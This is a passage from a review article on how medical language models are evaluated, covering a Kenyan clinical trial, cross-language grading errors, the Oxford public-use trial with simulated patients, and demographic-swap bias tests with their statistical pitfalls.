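| Clinic with sicker patients | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 16 of 1,600 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) | 32 of 2,000 (1.6%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients attend the clinic where treatment often fails. This composition error can happen whenever researchers randomise a modest number of clinicians without balancing the groups within each clinic.

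The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.6% would require roughly 52,000 patients under the same assumptions.

The panel also reviewed 2,000 visits and found better notes, more appropriate diagnoses and better treatment plans with AI Consult. It judged 92% of 1,000 sampled red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases and partly in another 57.3%. A vignette study scores advice as if clinicians will follow all of it, which may be one reason large gains in vignettes became a small and uncertain effect on patients.

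Only 136 of the patients in the trial (1.5%) were over 55, so it provides almost no evidence about older people with several illnesses. It also excluded emergencies and people the researchers could not contact afterwards. Agweyu and colleagues note that Penda already audits its care closely, and that the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards. But such clinics may lack the electronic records the tool depends on.

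### A trap in comparing languages

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested 56 models in 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. They built the test set, GlobMed, by having AI models translate medical questions and experts check samples of the translations. Nearly all the models did clearly worse in the four African languages than in the language of the original questions. Differences between graders cannot explain this gap, because the questions had fixed answers and the same key applied in every language. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may explain part of it.

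They also compared models' open answers to 30 HealthBench items in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba, and report that gaps between languages persisted. Open answers need a grader, and few people can grade medical advice in both English and Yoruba. Researchers may be tempted to use an automated grader for English and human experts for the other languages. The difference they observe is then

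observed gap = real gap in quality + difference in strictness between graders

Suppose a model's English answers deserve 4.0 out of 5 and its Yoruba answers deserve 3.5. If the English grader is accurate and the Yoruba experts are 0.76 points too generous, the Yoruba answers will score 4.26 and look better than the English ones. If the experts are too strict by the same amount, the gap will look more than twice as large as it is. An error of 0.76 is realistic because experts and an automated grader differed by that much on Japanese answers in *HealMed*. When each language has a different grader, the scores cannot show whether the model serves one language better than another.

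Yang and colleagues report the scores and grading protocol for the HealthBench comparison only in a supplement. A reader would need to check who graded each language before citing the comparison as evidence about Swahili or Yoruba. Thirty items is also a very small sample, and the Japanese project found that translated HealthBench items can carry over foreign medical rules.

The Rwandan study avoided most of this problem by using one panel of bilingual doctors for both languages. Larger projects could have the automated grader and the human experts score a shared set of answers in every language, then estimate the difference in strictness and subtract it.

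### The cost of waiting where doctors are scarce

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, reports that many frontline staff have no structured mentoring from experienced clinicians. For a nurse who works alone at night, a model is often the only available source of advice. A model that makes mistakes can still improve care if it makes fewer than the nurse would alone, and spending months perfecting its tests would deny that improvement to patients treated in the meantime.

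The trial allows a rough estimate of the harm that delay could cause. Its adjusted result corresponds to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 13 fewer to one more. If that result held for all of Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, a year's delay would mean about 2,000 additional treatment failures, but the interval runs from 5,200 additional failures to 400 fewer. The model itself cost four cents per patient. These figures give a network like Penda a good case for using the tool, even though the benefit is unproven.

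The main objection is that rare harms could outweigh a small average benefit. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm they attributed to AI Consult, but they stress that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. If none of 4,693 patients suffers a particular kind of harm, its true rate could still be about one in 1,600, or roughly 250 cases a year at Penda.

Health systems can study a tool while they introduce it, rather than delaying it or using it without evidence. Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians and compared them with the rest, so many patients could benefit while the researchers collected evidence. A health ministry could introduce a tool district by district in random order and learn about rarer outcomes from many more patients.

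This argument applies to people who already see a clinician. Agweyu and colleagues report that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had reached the health system. That supports the case for better advice in clinics, but the other 40% of deaths occur among people who had not reached care.

People who cannot afford the fare to a clinic, or who treat a fever with tablets from a market stall, are largely missing from the tests. Random sampling made the 507 Kenyan vignettes representative of their 12 strata in the pool of 5,107, but the pool contained only cases that nurses in three counties had chosen to write down. People who never reached a clinic had no chance of selection, and a larger random sample from the same pool would not change that. Their illnesses may be more advanced when they seek help, and they may be unable to get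 the tests or medicines that a model recommends.

The Rwandan questions probably come closer to these patients, because community health workers operate outside clinics. But the questions describe the patients in the health workers' words. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to record real consultations between Rwandan community health workers and patients, which would preserve what the patients say. To include people who see no health worker at all, researchers would have to sample households instead of consultations, ask about recent illnesses whether or not anyone sought care, and build test cases from the answers. Including these people matters most when testing chatbots that people use without a clinician, since a chatbot may be the only source of advice for someone who never reaches a clinic.

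## The Oxford trial: real members of the public and simulated patients

When someone consults a chatbot without a clinician, the outcome depends on what they tell it and how they interpret its reply. Most tests skip both steps, because the researchers enter a complete case and mark the model's answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the whole exchange with 1,298 adults in the UK. The Oxford-led team then repeated the test with simulated patients in place of people.

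### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life, and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case, and the researchers combined their lists.

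The scenarios included a common cold, gallstones and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain that can quickly be fatal). Each described the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. Some details were irrelevant, so participants had to work out which mattered.

The researchers recruited participants between August and October 2024 through Prolific, an online platform where people are paid to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, and participants did not know which model they had. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's.

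Each person worked through one or two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. They chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' combined list.

### What the participants concluded

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

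The models were much less accurate at choosing the level of care, and were right in 56.3% of cases on their own. Participants with a chatbot were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

The fall from 95% to below 35% is large, but choosing the right level of care matters more for a patient's safety, and users were only partly responsible for the errors in that choice. A person who always followed Llama 3's choice would have been right 48.8% of the time. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of similar decisions and found accuracy of 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for lay people. These ranges overlap, so even perfect communication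 with such a model might improve people's choices only modestly.

### Where the information was lost

A user's final answer could omit a relevant condition even if the model had mentioned it. The model might also never have mentioned the condition, perhaps because the user had left out a symptom.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full text | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participant named one afterwards |
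|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost before the model made a relevant suggestion and at least 34 points afterwards. Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

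Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete US telephone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain.

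In the most alarming example, two people described the haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this as inconsistency, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important sign of a haemorrhage. The other person still should have been sent to emergency care, because both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The example shows how much can depend on one word that a lay person has no reason to think important.

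*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of medical chatbots start too late, after someone has already put the patient's problem into words. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. The Oxford trial starts earlier than most, but its participants still had a written description to work from, while real patients have to put their symptoms into words themselves.

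The loss after the model's reply needs a different remedy. In interviews for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people said they used symptom apps and language models to gather and analyse information but made the final decision themselves. A chatbot that lists several possibilities without identifying the most likely or most dangerous one leaves the hardest part of that decision to the user.

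### Simulated patients did better than people

For the simulated version, the researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It read a scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran this ten times for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

| | Real participants with a chatbot | Simulated patients |
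|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | 57.3% |

The simulated patients chose the right level of care about as often as the models had alone. A developer relying on this test would have concluded that having patients converse with the models barely reduced accuracy.

The simulated patients also lacked human variety, so ten runs of one simulated patient were more like one person answering ten times than like ten people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten runs chose the right level of care or none did. If ten real people each had an even chance of choosing correctly, they would all be right or all be wrong about once in 500 attempts.

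This makes the results less precise than they seem. The published margin of error for the 57.3% is 5.6 points, which treats the 300 conversations as independent. If each combination in effect supplies one observation, the sample size is closer to 30 and the margin is about 18 points:

1.96 × √(0.573 × 0.427/30) = 0.177

More runs would not help, just as more ratings from the same nine clinicians would not have helped with Med-PaLM. The margin also does not measure whether the simulated patient behaves like real ones. This is an extreme composition error, because the whole sample is one invented person.

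A simulation that scored too high could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find difficult. Bean and colleagues calculated how real people's scores on each scenario changed with the simulated patients' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people did too. For choosing the level of care, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For naming a condition, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01.

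The slopes for level of care may understate the simulation's value. If real people scored 30% on every scenario that the simulated patients always got wrong, and 65% on every scenario they always got right, the slope would be only 0.35, even though the simulation had separated hard scenarios from easy ones perfectly. The estimates are also imprecise because there are only ten scenarios per model. But the slopes for naming a condition are close to zero, so they give no evidence that the simulation could predict where people would struggle with that task.

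Exam questions did not predict users' results any better. The models' scores on 236 MedQA questions, picked to cover the same conditions, were largely unrelated to how people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

### Why simulated users make poor stand-ins

The Oxford simulation used one model and one prompt, so a better simulator might have done better. Research on customer service suggests that choosing a more capable model may not be enough. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators attempt the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all the information early, rarely showed real uncertainty, and changed course instead of complaining when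 the system made a mistake. On a 0 to 100 scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

In about half of the Oxford conversations that the researchers read closely, participants left symptoms out of their first message. A simulated patient who gives every symptom at the start would hide this problem.

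Simulated users also resemble some people more than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, selected 18 online shopping tasks and compared a GPT-4o agent's success with real and simulated users. They grouped the tasks into six levels of difficulty and calculated an average error:

error = sum over levels of (share of tasks at that level × |success with real users − success with simulated users|)

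The results for people aged 18 to 34, about 40 in each group, were:

| Real users | Agent's success rate | Error of the simulation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The researchers chose equal numbers of tasks on which simulated users had succeeded 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time, so the simulated average was 50% by design. Across all ages, that happens to be close to the real rate for speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) and well above the rate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). A company that tested only with simulated users would not have seen the gap between the two groups.

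Some of the error comes from chance rather than unrealistic simulation. The simulated users failed tasks at the 0% level in all five attempts, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. Real users would therefore do better on these tasks even if the simulation were perfect. This inflates the error for every group but does not explain why the error differs between groups.

Neither of these studies is about health, but *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared virtual patients run by language models with transcripts of people trained to play patients with respiratory illness. The virtual patients matched the clinical content of the transcripts fairly well but differed in conversational style and expressed more negative emotion. Because the people in the transcripts were playing a role, the models may differ from real patients more than these results suggest.

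### Simulated readers of discharge summaries

Hospitals would also like to know whether patients will understand the documents they receive. In *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict this for different kinds of patients. They had 99 people from Prolific each read three of four real discharge summaries, which explain a patient's treatment and follow-up on leaving hospital. Participants answered ten questions about each summary. Eight were about information, such as whether the reader knew the diagnosis, and two asked how clear and how difficult the summary was.

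Four models then answered the same questions while playing people of a given age, sex, ethnicity, level of education and use of healthcare. For each question, the researchers counted how many options separated the model's most common answer from that of the matching group of people. They also split each group of people in half at random and compared the halves, to show how much agreement is realistic. Lower numbers in the table mean a closer match.

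| | Information, no degree | Information, degree | Clarity, no degree | Clarity, degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.38 | 1.13 |
| Two halves of the real group | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

All the models differed from people more than people differed from one another. On the information questions, all four matched graduates better than they matched people without a degree, which Ma and colleagues treat as their most consistent subgroup result. This result is weaker than it looks, because the average gap was about 0.1 and the two halves of the group without a degree also differed from each other by 0.08 more than the two halves of the graduates did. When the researchers compared all the answers instead of only the most common ones,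 two of the four models matched people without a degree slightly better.

The questions about clarity produced a much larger gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers were more than twice as far from those of people without a degree as from those of graduates. A hospital that used it to check a leaflet could easily miss that less educated patients found the leaflet confusing. But there were only eight of these comparisons, and GPT-5.2 showed a small difference in the other direction. Differences between men and women were mostly smaller and followed no consistent pattern.

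The models also chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" less often than people did. That is a serious fault in a tool for finding confusing documents, because such a tool needs to imitate confused readers.

The two samples also differed in age. The researchers had the models play people aged 25, 45 and 65, but only one of the 99 participants was 65 or older. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from comparing older simulated patients with younger real people. For the same reason, the study cannot show how well the models imitate older patients, who receive many of the discharge summaries.

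### How well the Oxford sample matched the public

The Oxford team used stratified recruitment to make each group resemble the UK's adult population. Researchers using this method divide the population by characteristics such as age and sex, work out how many people each part should supply, and recruit that many from the panel. This corrects the mix on the chosen characteristics, but it does not make a 75-year-old on a survey website typical of 75-year-olds, because those who never go online could not be selected.

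Participants also had to speak English. People who struggle with English or with computers would probably have had more trouble with a chatbot, but they might have had more trouble with a search engine too, so it is hard to say whether including them would have widened or narrowed the gap between the groups.

The participants also did not have the conditions they read about. A person in pain can answer questions that the scenario did not cover, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully than a participant paid £2.25. But fear and exhaustion may make it harder to describe symptoms or weigh advice. Only a study of people with real symptoms could show which effect is larger.

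Dropouts are a smaller concern. Of the 493 people who started but did not finish, 392 left during the opening survey, before they had used a chatbot or any other source. The other 101 were spread fairly evenly across the four groups, so their leaving probably did not distort the comparison. Dropouts may still have left the sample more patient and more comfortable with reading than the public is.

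A sample that matches the population includes too few people from small groups to study them separately. A group that makes up 5% of the public would give about 30 of the 600 responses in each arm, from roughly 16 people. If 34% of those responses named a relevant condition, the margin of error would be at least 17 points, compared with about 4 for the whole arm. A trial designed to study such groups would have to oversample them.

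The article gives no accuracy figures for demographic subgroups, but in the supplement Bean and colleagues break down the results by sex and test whether education, English fluency and experience with language models affected them. Men and women each gave about half the responses, enough for a useful comparison. The analysis of fluency is less informative because the trial admitted only English speakers.

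The sample of cases was much narrower than the sample of people. All ten scenarios described common conditions with an answer that three doctors could agree on. Each scenario supplied about a tenth of the responses, although colds are far more common than brain haemorrhages in daily life. So the 34.5% is not an estimate of how often members of the public would name the right condition for their own symptoms.

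### What has changed since 2024

The three models in the trial are now far behind the best ones, so its percentages are results for 2024 models. The trial's lesson about testing doesn't depend on those percentages, but newer models may lose less information in conversation, for instance by asking better questions.

Most of the newer evidence still comes from models tested without users. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 short cases to 22 ChatGPT models. o1-mini was the most accurate, at 74%, and newer models were not better overall. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* is more recent and covers three models' answers to respiratory questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgently a patient needed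 care. The Oxford trial found that such scores poorly predict what users will do, so neither study can show whether people now get better advice.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Google's health app offered the study to 5,960 US adults. Participants used either a plain chatbot or one of two versions designed to guide them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Those with a guided version more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. This supports the idea that a chatbot can take over some of the work that the Oxford participants did badly. It does not contradict the Oxford result, because every participant had some form of AI and the study measured how prepared people felt, not whether they made the right decision.

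A trial registered in 2026 comes closer to repeating the Oxford study. *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, describes a plan to enrol 525 adults and assign them to ChatGPT, Gemini or sources without AI. Some would first receive three minutes of training. As in Oxford, the outcomes include naming relevant conditions and choosing the right care. The trial was due to end in July 2026. If the researchers divided people equally among the six combinations of source and training, each group would have fewer than 90 people. A comparison between any two groups could then miss a difference as large as the one between Oxford's chatbot users and its control group.

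By the standards of medical research, repeating the Oxford trial at full size would not cost much more than a simulation. Payments to its 1,298 participants came to about £2,900, before platform fees and staff time. Simulated patients are still useful for finding obvious faults before a trial, or for testing emergencies that would be dangerous to try on ill people. Developers could first run them on the Oxford scenarios and compare the results with those of the real participants, whose conversations Bean and colleagues have made public.

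## Tests that change only the patient's demographic details

A trial like Oxford's can provide little evidence about small groups. The demographic-swap test avoids this problem by using written cases instead of people. Researchers copy a vignette, changing only a label such as "Black", "low-income" or "woman", and give the model each copy in a separate conversation so that it cannot compare them.

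Each case serves as its own control, so a difference in advice cannot be due to one group being sicker than another. Researchers can create as many cases from a rare group as they like without recruiting anyone. They also don't need to know the right answer, because two versions of the same case should get the same advice unless the changed detail matters medically.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

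In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency-department cases, changing only the patient's background. Each case had 32 versions, and the models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations in total, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. TechTarget reported that half of the cases were real and half synthetic, and that one of the 32 versions was a control with no demographic label. The recommendations covered urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

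Models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those labelled as low-income. The 2026 review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. It reports that these patterns appeared in all nine models, and that LGBTQIA+ patients received recommendations for mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as other groups. That ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a rise from 1% to 6% would affect far fewer patients than one from 10% to 60%.

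The income result is the clearest evidence of unfair treatment, because a scan is equally useful for finding a bleed in a rich patient and a poor one. The housing result is harder to interpret, because some of the extra urgency could be good care. A doctor may rightly admit a homeless patient with pneumonia who could have recovered at home if they had one.

### Patients that models invent

Another method has no vignette at all. Researchers ask a model to invent a patient with a given disease, repeat the request many times, and compare the resulting patients with real disease statistics. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, did this at Flinders University in Australia with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. For each of 18 conditions, the researchers ran ten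 versions of the request 100 times, which gave 36,000 patients from the two models. They specified a US population and calculated, for each group and condition,

misrepresentation = share of the model's patients − share of real patients

If 60% of a model's HIV patients were Black, compared with 40% of real ones, the misrepresentation would be +20 percentage points. The study repeated earlier work on GPT-4 by other researchers, whose results appear in the first column.

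| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median misrepresentation of Black patients | +15 points | +44 points | +31 points |
| Conditions with a racial gap above 20 points | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with a gender gap above 20 points | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

A model could produce these gaps even if its information about who gets a disease were accurate. Suppose that 40% of real patients with a disease are Black, 35% are white and 25% belong to other groups. A model that always described the most common kind of patient would make all of its patients Black, even if it had learned these figures exactly. Docking and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 of its patients. The reasoning often included a statement that a disease was more prevalent in some group, without any percentages.

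The method measures the demographics of the patients in a model's cases, not how the model treats patients. It matters for validation because developers increasingly have models write vignettes and play patients. If developers let the model choose the demographics, the sample may be badly skewed. They could avoid this by drawing each patient's age, sex and ethnicity from real statistics, then asking the model to write the rest.

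Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, used both methods on three Chinese models. They compared 8,289 invented patients with national data for hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B. The results for hypertension show how much the models differed:

| Share of hypertension patients | National data | Ernie | Qwen | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
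| Ethnic minority | 10.3% | 1.5% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Low education | 79.5% | 90.9% | 17.8% | 33.3% |
| Low income | 78.5% | 94.8% | 43.9% | 73.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, the models consistently over-represented people with high education and high incomes. That is true of the three models combined, but Ernie under-represented these groups for hypertension and diabetes.

For the swap test, Liu and colleagues took 19 teaching cases and varied sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in all 32 combinations. They ran each version 25 times on each model, producing 45,600 answers. In 11 of the 19 cases, changing at least one characteristic significantly altered how highly the models ranked the diagnosis that experts preferred. Sex made a difference in eight cases and ethnicity in seven. But each comparison used about 1,200 answers per side, enough to make even a small shift statistically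 significant. Apart from some advantage for insured patients, no group consistently did better. The pattern was clearer in the models' advice on care, where they recommended pain medication more often for men and more often referred ethnic minorities, poor people and the uninsured to other hospitals.

### How patients write

Real patients rarely state their income or ethnicity in a message, but the way they write may reflect their education, first language or state of mind. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether such differences change a model's advice. They took 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit and altered each in nine ways. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the language more uncertain or more colourful, added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, and put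 the text entirely in lower case or capitals. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or receive a resource such as a laboratory test.

The table shows some results for the question about managing at home. The figures are averages across the four models, in percentage points relative to the original messages.

| Change to the message | Increase in changed answers | Increase in answers that reduced care |
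|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that advice to manage at home rose by 7 to 9 percent. In the paper it summarizes, that range refers to changed recommendations. The increase in recommendations for reduced care was smaller, and for typos it was too small to distinguish from zero. The paper also reports about 7 percent more errors for female than for male patients after the researchers inserted extra spaces.

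Nobody from these groups wrote the messages. Typos represented the writing of people with limited English or little computer experience, and a language model produced the uncertain and colourful versions. Colourful language can also carry medical information, since a patient who calls a headache unbearable may have a worse headache.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians react to wording as models do by having ten physicians and five models judge similar cases. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority opinion of three physicians on the original version. GPT-4o agreed with it 91.7% of the time on the original cases, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the language was colourful. Google's MedGemma had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points.

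The researchers then looked only at cases in which the physicians' majority opinion stayed the same after the change. Across all changes, GPT-4o's accuracy on these cases fell by 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. These losses are good evidence that wording affects the models even when doctors see no reason to change the decision. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but this does not show that wording affects them less, because the researchers had selected the cases on which their majority opinion stayed the same.

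The two MIT studies also differed in the direction of the errors: in 2025 the altered messages led models to recommend less care, whereas in 2026 most models recommended more care than the physicians thought necessary, often more so after a change. The reason for the difference is unclear because the models, cases and answer keys were all partly different. A developer could not assume from either study that a new model would recommend too much care rather than too little.

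### Decisions that change when nothing has changed

A swap test counts changed answers, but language models generate text partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same message. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their software, FairMedAgent, takes a model through an emergency visit in which the model assesses urgency, orders tests, reads preset results, prescribes and writes the documentation. The researchers ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changing anything, and checked six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient.

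Ten runs of each case form 45 pairs, so 16 cases with six decisions each gave 4,320 comparisons. The main model, which the software identified as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, gave conflicting answers in 374 of them, or 8.7% (95% interval 5.6% to 11.7%). Bellibatlu and colleagues call this rate the instability floor. It was lowest for moving a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9%), which the instructions never defined. For admission it was 14.2%. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no clear relation to the model's size or maker.

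Developers can reduce a model's randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer never gave conflicting answers. But a model they reached over the internet gave conflicting answers in 2.3% of comparisons, probably because of how the provider's hardware handles many users' requests together. Taking the majority answer from five runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 removed only 39% of its noise. A hospital therefore has to measure this baseline noise with the same settings and service it plans to use.

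Suppose that a model changes 8% of its decisions when the prompts are identical and 10% when the researchers swap the patient's ethnicity, with 500 pairs in each test. The margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/500 + 0.10 × 0.90/500) = 3.5 points

The 2-point excess could therefore easily be due to chance. A researcher who had run only the swapped prompts might have reported that ethnicity changed one decision in ten.

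The result does not show that the model is fair, either. If a model recommends admission with probability p on the original version and q on the swapped one, its answers differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = average of the two noise floors + (q − p)²

where the noise floor for the original version is 2p(1 − p), and likewise for the other. Suppose the swap raises the chance of admission from 20% to 30%. The two floors are 32% and 42%, which average 37%, and the flip rate is 38%. A 10-point change in the chance of admission, which would matter a great deal to patients, adds only one point to the flip rate. Taken at face value, the 2-point excess in the example could reflect a shift of 14 points in every case.

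Counting how many changes go in each direction is much more informative. If 50 decisions changed after the swap and the label had no effect, about half should have moved towards more care and half towards less. A split of 38 to 12 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a label that raised the chance of a decision by 10 percentage points in every case. A test of direction detected the effect 94% of the time with 300 cases, but only 44% with 100. When the label raised the chance in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the same test almost always missed the effect. Detecting such effects requires many runs of each version of each case.

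Noise is therefore a serious problem for studies that ask each question once and count changed answers, but a much smaller one for the Mount Sinai study. Random changes would not consistently give rich patients more scans, and over 1,000 cases they would largely cancel out. Omar and colleagues also reran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions.

FairMedAgent contains almost no evidence of its own on bias. In a pilot with four cases, 6 of 24 decisions changed when the patient became a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, but 5 of 24 changed even when the patient's description stayed the same. The researchers do not claim to have found a demographic effect, and they found that a prompt in the pilot had been worded inconsistently.

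The clinical review was also limited. One geriatrician looked at four draft lists of acceptable decisions, two of them outside her specialty, and never returned the signed form confirming her review. The noise figures do not depend on those lists, since a model can give contradictory answers whether or not either is right. But the researchers deliberately included borderline cases among the 16 they used, and a model is more likely to change its answer on those, so the noise floor for a clinic's ordinary patients could be quite different.

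### What a label leaves out

A swap test can show that a model treats people differently without good reason, even if its cases are not a representative sample of patients. It can measure how often this happens in practice only if the cases resemble the clinic's. Otherwise, the choice of cases can introduce composition error. For example, if a demographic label changes the model's advice mainly in borderline cases, a test with a larger share of those cases than the clinic has will overstate how often the advice would change there.

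No swap test can measure the error rate in a real subgroup, because changing a label leaves the symptoms and wording unchanged. In FairMedAgent, one line says that a patient has limited English, but the description that follows is as fluent as everyone else's. A real patient might leave out the most important symptom because they don't know the word for it. Similarly, a low-income label does not make a scan unaffordable or a clinic hard to reach. Measuring those effects requires real patients from the group.

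Testing with explicit demographic labels can also make a model look fairer than it is. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that real records contain clues to a patient's background, such as names, postcodes and doctors' phrasing, and that a model might respond to these clues while ignoring an explicit label. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked for associations that do not appear openly in models' answers. The study asked ten models to match words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" to one of two groups of patients. All ten tended to make stereotyped matches, and those matches predicted their choices in related decisions. But the models had to assign each word to one group or the other, whereas in ordinary use a model can treat patients from both groups alike.

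There is little published evidence about bias in actual use. Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, reviewed 38 studies published up to January 2025. Most found some bias and four found no significant bias, but none of the 38 directly assessed bias that arises once a model is in use.

### Results on newer models

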